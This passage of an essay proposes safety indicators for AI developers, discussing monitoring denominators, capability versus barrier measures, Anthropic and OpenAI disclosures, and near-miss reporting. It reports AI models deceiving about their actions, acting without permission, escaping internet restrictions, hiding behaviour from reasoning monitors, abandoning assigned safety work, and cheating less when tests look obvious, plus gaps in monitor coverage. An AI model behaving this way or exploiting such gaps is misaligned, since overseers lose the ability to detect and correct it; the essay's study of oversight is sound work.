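The rate of unauthorised actions per monitored hour depends on which work the company monitors, as well as on how its agents behave. Suppose the agents work a million hours every quarter. In the first quarter the company monitors 400,000 of those hours and stops 80 unauthorised actions, or 2 per 10,000 monitored hours. In the second quarter it monitors 800,000 hours and stops 120, or 1.5 per 10,000. The count has risen by half and the rate has fallen by a quarter, but the agents could be behaving exactly as before. This would be the case if the original 400,000 hours again produced 80 unauthorised actions, and the newly monitored work was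 less risky and produced 40. To find out, the company would have to compare the same kind of work in both quarters.

### Capability measures and barrier measures

Much of what AI developers measure fits none of these rows, because it concerns how dangerous a system could be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve developers. Such policies typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

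A capability measure estimates what a system could do, and a barrier measure shows whether the safeguards work. At a chemical plant, the quantity of toxic gas on site would be a capability measure, and the share of gas alarms that pass their tests would be a barrier measure.

One of Anthropic's capability measures is CoBench, a set of technical problems that its staff had already solved. According to the company's August 2026 report on catastrophic risks, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an internal system called Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8 percent of the problems, compared with 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. The score is useful, but it does not measure the company's safeguards, and it would be the same if every monitor were switched off.

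Unlike gas in a tank, AI models may get better at defeating safeguards as they become more capable, so a barrier measure can become outdated as soon as a developer trains a new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. If 1,000 independent attempts all failed, the rule of three would still allow a success rate of up to 0.3 percent, and a stronger model might succeed more often.

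How a model tends to behave matters too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that OpenAI treats alignment, which makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, as a safeguard alongside monitoring and security. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it was too capable. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

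### What developers have published

Developers mostly publish individual cases of harmful events outside the company. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm. Other companies can learn how attackers work from such cases, but nobody can calculate a rate from a selection of them.

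Anthropic has published rates for some unauthorised actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises the company's monitoring results for Mythos Preview. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 100 per million completions (single responses) and transferred data without authority in fewer than 2 per million.

The first figure is less reassuring for long tasks. If an agent needs 500 completions to finish a job, a rate of 0.01 percent per completion would mean it gets around a restriction in about one job in 20, assuming the events are independent. The figures also cover only what the monitors detected. Anthropic's monitoring has a second stage that reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi reports that in two cases this stage also removed most of the genuine detections.

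The chapter on "safety process failures" in Anthropic's August report has the best material on failed safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the largest of these failures. For eleven months, a filter meant to catch dangerous conversations about biological weapons did not run on a system that collected feedback from contractors. According to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a setting for internal tests had switched off both the filter's blocking and its log of suspicious conversations. This was a common-cause failure, because one setting disabled both a barrier and the record that would have revealed the problem.

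Anthropic later searched the saved conversations with another model, checked 62 of the flagged ones by hand and found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. An incident database that included only harmful events would record nothing. Even in row 3, the failure might count as only one event, the same as a filter failure that lasted an hour. The length of the failure and the 133 million unfiltered exchanges are much better indicators of the danger.

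Another failure affected monitoring itself. Anthropic's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before it answers. If the program that scores the model during training can also see this reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever earns a good score, and the monitors can no longer rely on it. Anthropic discovered that it had exposed the reasoning by mistake in the following shares of training episodes:

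| Model | Share of episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures come close to a proper indicator, because they have a denominator and Anthropic calculated them for several models. They may still be too low, since Anthropic had more than once believed it had removed almost all the leaks and then found others. Mythos Preview, which had the highest share, was also noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning.

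Alarms rarely revealed such problems. In one experiment, agents doing safety research decided to stop looking for new ways to make models misbehave and recorded the decision in a shared notebook. The automatic scores looked normal, and staff found out three days later when somebody read the notebook. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the breach of April 2026, which the company discovered only in July.

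Time to detection would therefore be a useful addition to row 3, but the average includes only failures that somebody has found. A company that searches its old records and finds a fault from last year will have a worse average than if it had never looked.

Anthropic has also published some upkeep figures. Its August report, which covers the period to 15 July 2026, gives the share of internal activity that its automatic monitors checked. The main categories, which cover most internal users, were roughly:

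| Internal activity | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Exchanges in the most common coding software in which an action might have a large effect | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |

Staff then read about 50 of the most worrying records a week. Anthropic admitted that a model aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

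After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published targets and announced tighter controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to Help Net Security, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern emerging. If an alert suggests that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. In November, the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) said that OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

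The indicator would be the share of alerts and drills in which OpenAI met its own limits, rather than the limits themselves. It should also cover what staff decided, because in June 2026 an alarm went off as intended and staff let the tests continue.

OpenAI has directly tested a safeguard at least one more time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an internal model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model, built a new monitor and replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that those they missed were of low severity. This is good evidence that the monitor was an improvement, but OpenAI had learned from these failures when it built the new safeguards, which might do worse against unfamiliar failures.

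### Who checks the figures?

Most of these figures come from the companies' own records. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's regular Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic published the first of these reports in February 2026 to assess the catastrophic risk from its systems. METR then reviewed the section on automated AI research. The *Updated Review* lists unpublished evidence that Anthropic shared, including an internal review of the report and some results of internal monitoring. METR (2026) released both versions of its review, so readers can see what changed. By contrast, nobody had requested an outside review of the August report through the trust that helps govern Anthropic, although the company's policy has allowed this since April.

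The February report also shows how a company reporting on itself can miss a broken barrier. When Anthropic published the report, the filter for biological weapons was off on the contractors' system, which the company had not included in its assessment. In August it retrospectively raised one of the February risk ratings from "very low" to "low". An outside reviewer who read only the February report could not have found the fault either, because finding it required checking which systems the filter was running on.

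Evaluators who work inside a company could do this. In September 2026 the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. How much this helps will depend on which logs the evaluators can read and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

The same month, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out initial guidelines and calls full safety cases an "aspirational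 north star". By November the company said it had introduced safety cases as a process.

Indicators could help keep a safety case up to date. Suppose a developer argues that its training is safe partly because agents cannot reach the internet. If an agent does reach the internet, the argument no longer holds, and the developer should stop training until it has repaired the barrier or found other evidence. In September, an agent at OpenAI got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

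Companies may soon write some common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted article on ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI wants the first shared check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not set the threshold. Common definitions would make companies easier to compare. They would also raise the steelworkers' union's objection to RP 754, that an industry should not design its own measures without enough outside influence.

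The proposed near-miss reporting schemes would let outsiders learn about rows 2 and 3. Under Wei and Heim's definitions, a broken filter would be a hazard, and an unauthorised action stopped in time would be a near miss. AI developers could report both to a body that cannot punish them, as American pilots do, and still report serious harm to a regulator. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make their own work look bad, which is another reason to use a separate body.

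### Why a precursor has no reliable chance of escalation

AI developers can't yet weight precursors as nuclear analysts do, because there is no agreed model of how an event such as an agent's attempt to copy a password could lead, step by step, to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's estimate for new kinds of biological weapon shows how uncertain even a simple chain can be. According to thezvi, the August report gives these ranges:

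- 1 to 10 percent for the chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon;
- 1 to 10 percent for the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- 5 to 20 percent per decade for the chance that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident.

With ten such groups, multiplying the lowest figures gives about 1 in 20,000 per decade, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 50:

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005

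10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The second result is 400 times the first, although none of the three ranges looks very wide. thezvi thinks even the higher figures are too low. And this is one of the better-understood dangers, whose steps people can list.

Tests of the barriers would narrow the range if models behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere, but they may not. Anthropic trained an experimental version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated significantly less when the task was described as a test for cheating. A developer that measured its safeguards only in obvious tests could therefore greatly underestimate the failure rate.

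Until analysts have a better model, a developer could report which barriers an agent got past, which remained and whether they shared a weakness, instead of making up a probability.

### Objections

*Indicators may invite box-ticking.* In a 2024 review of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days past its three-month limit. It said the delay had improved the quality of the evaluations, and it extended the limit to six months. The change may well have been sensible, but an indicator of whether tests were done on time would have changed from missed to met without any change in the tests.

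The British safety regulator advised chemical plants to count equipment that works instead of inspections done on schedule. An AI developer can apply this to its filters by regularly feeding them examples they should catch and recording the share they miss. One planted conversation a day could have exposed the broken filter for biological weapons within a day or so, if the check did not depend on the same setting as the filter. Staff could still choose easy examples, so outsiders should supply some of them.

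*Companies may hide near misses* because publishing their failures can make them look worse in the statistics than companies that keep quiet. For example, the OECD's incident monitor listed the publication of Anthropic's August report as an incident or hazard in its own right, under the title *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026).

Developers could reduce this incentive by not tying bonuses to low counts in row 2, and by publishing next to the count the share of activity they monitor. Staff also need a safe way to report problems. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and expanded its internal reporting channels in 2026. A determined company could still hide a serious near miss, so access to the original logs matters more than another published total.

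*Disclosure may help attackers.* Wei and Heim consider it essential to share information about safety hazards, but accept that sharing security vulnerabilities is risky. AI adds an unusual difficulty because models learn from public text. Anthropic found that it had repeatedly trained models on published examples of a model pretending to be aligned, despite filters meant to exclude them. A detailed account of how to evade a monitor could reach a future model in the same way.

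A developer can publish how often a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it. Anthropic (2025) similarly removed some passages from the public version of an earlier report, showed them to METR and asked whether the omissions were appropriate. The public then has to trust the reviewer, but that is better than trusting only the company.

Adding the four rows into a single score would suggest knowledge that no one has, since nobody knows how many stopped actions are as dangerous as one broken filter. A table that lists the rows separately, with their denominators and margins of error, may also suggest too much certainty, but it is less likely to. Vague labels have the same problem. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and thezvi doubts that these terms have a strict definition.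 With a figure such as 5.1 percent, a reader can at least ask how the company arrived at it.

The table also has no row for dangers that nobody has thought of. The internal model that OpenAI suspended in July had failed in ways that its existing tests did not cover, so running all of those tests on time would not have revealed the failures.
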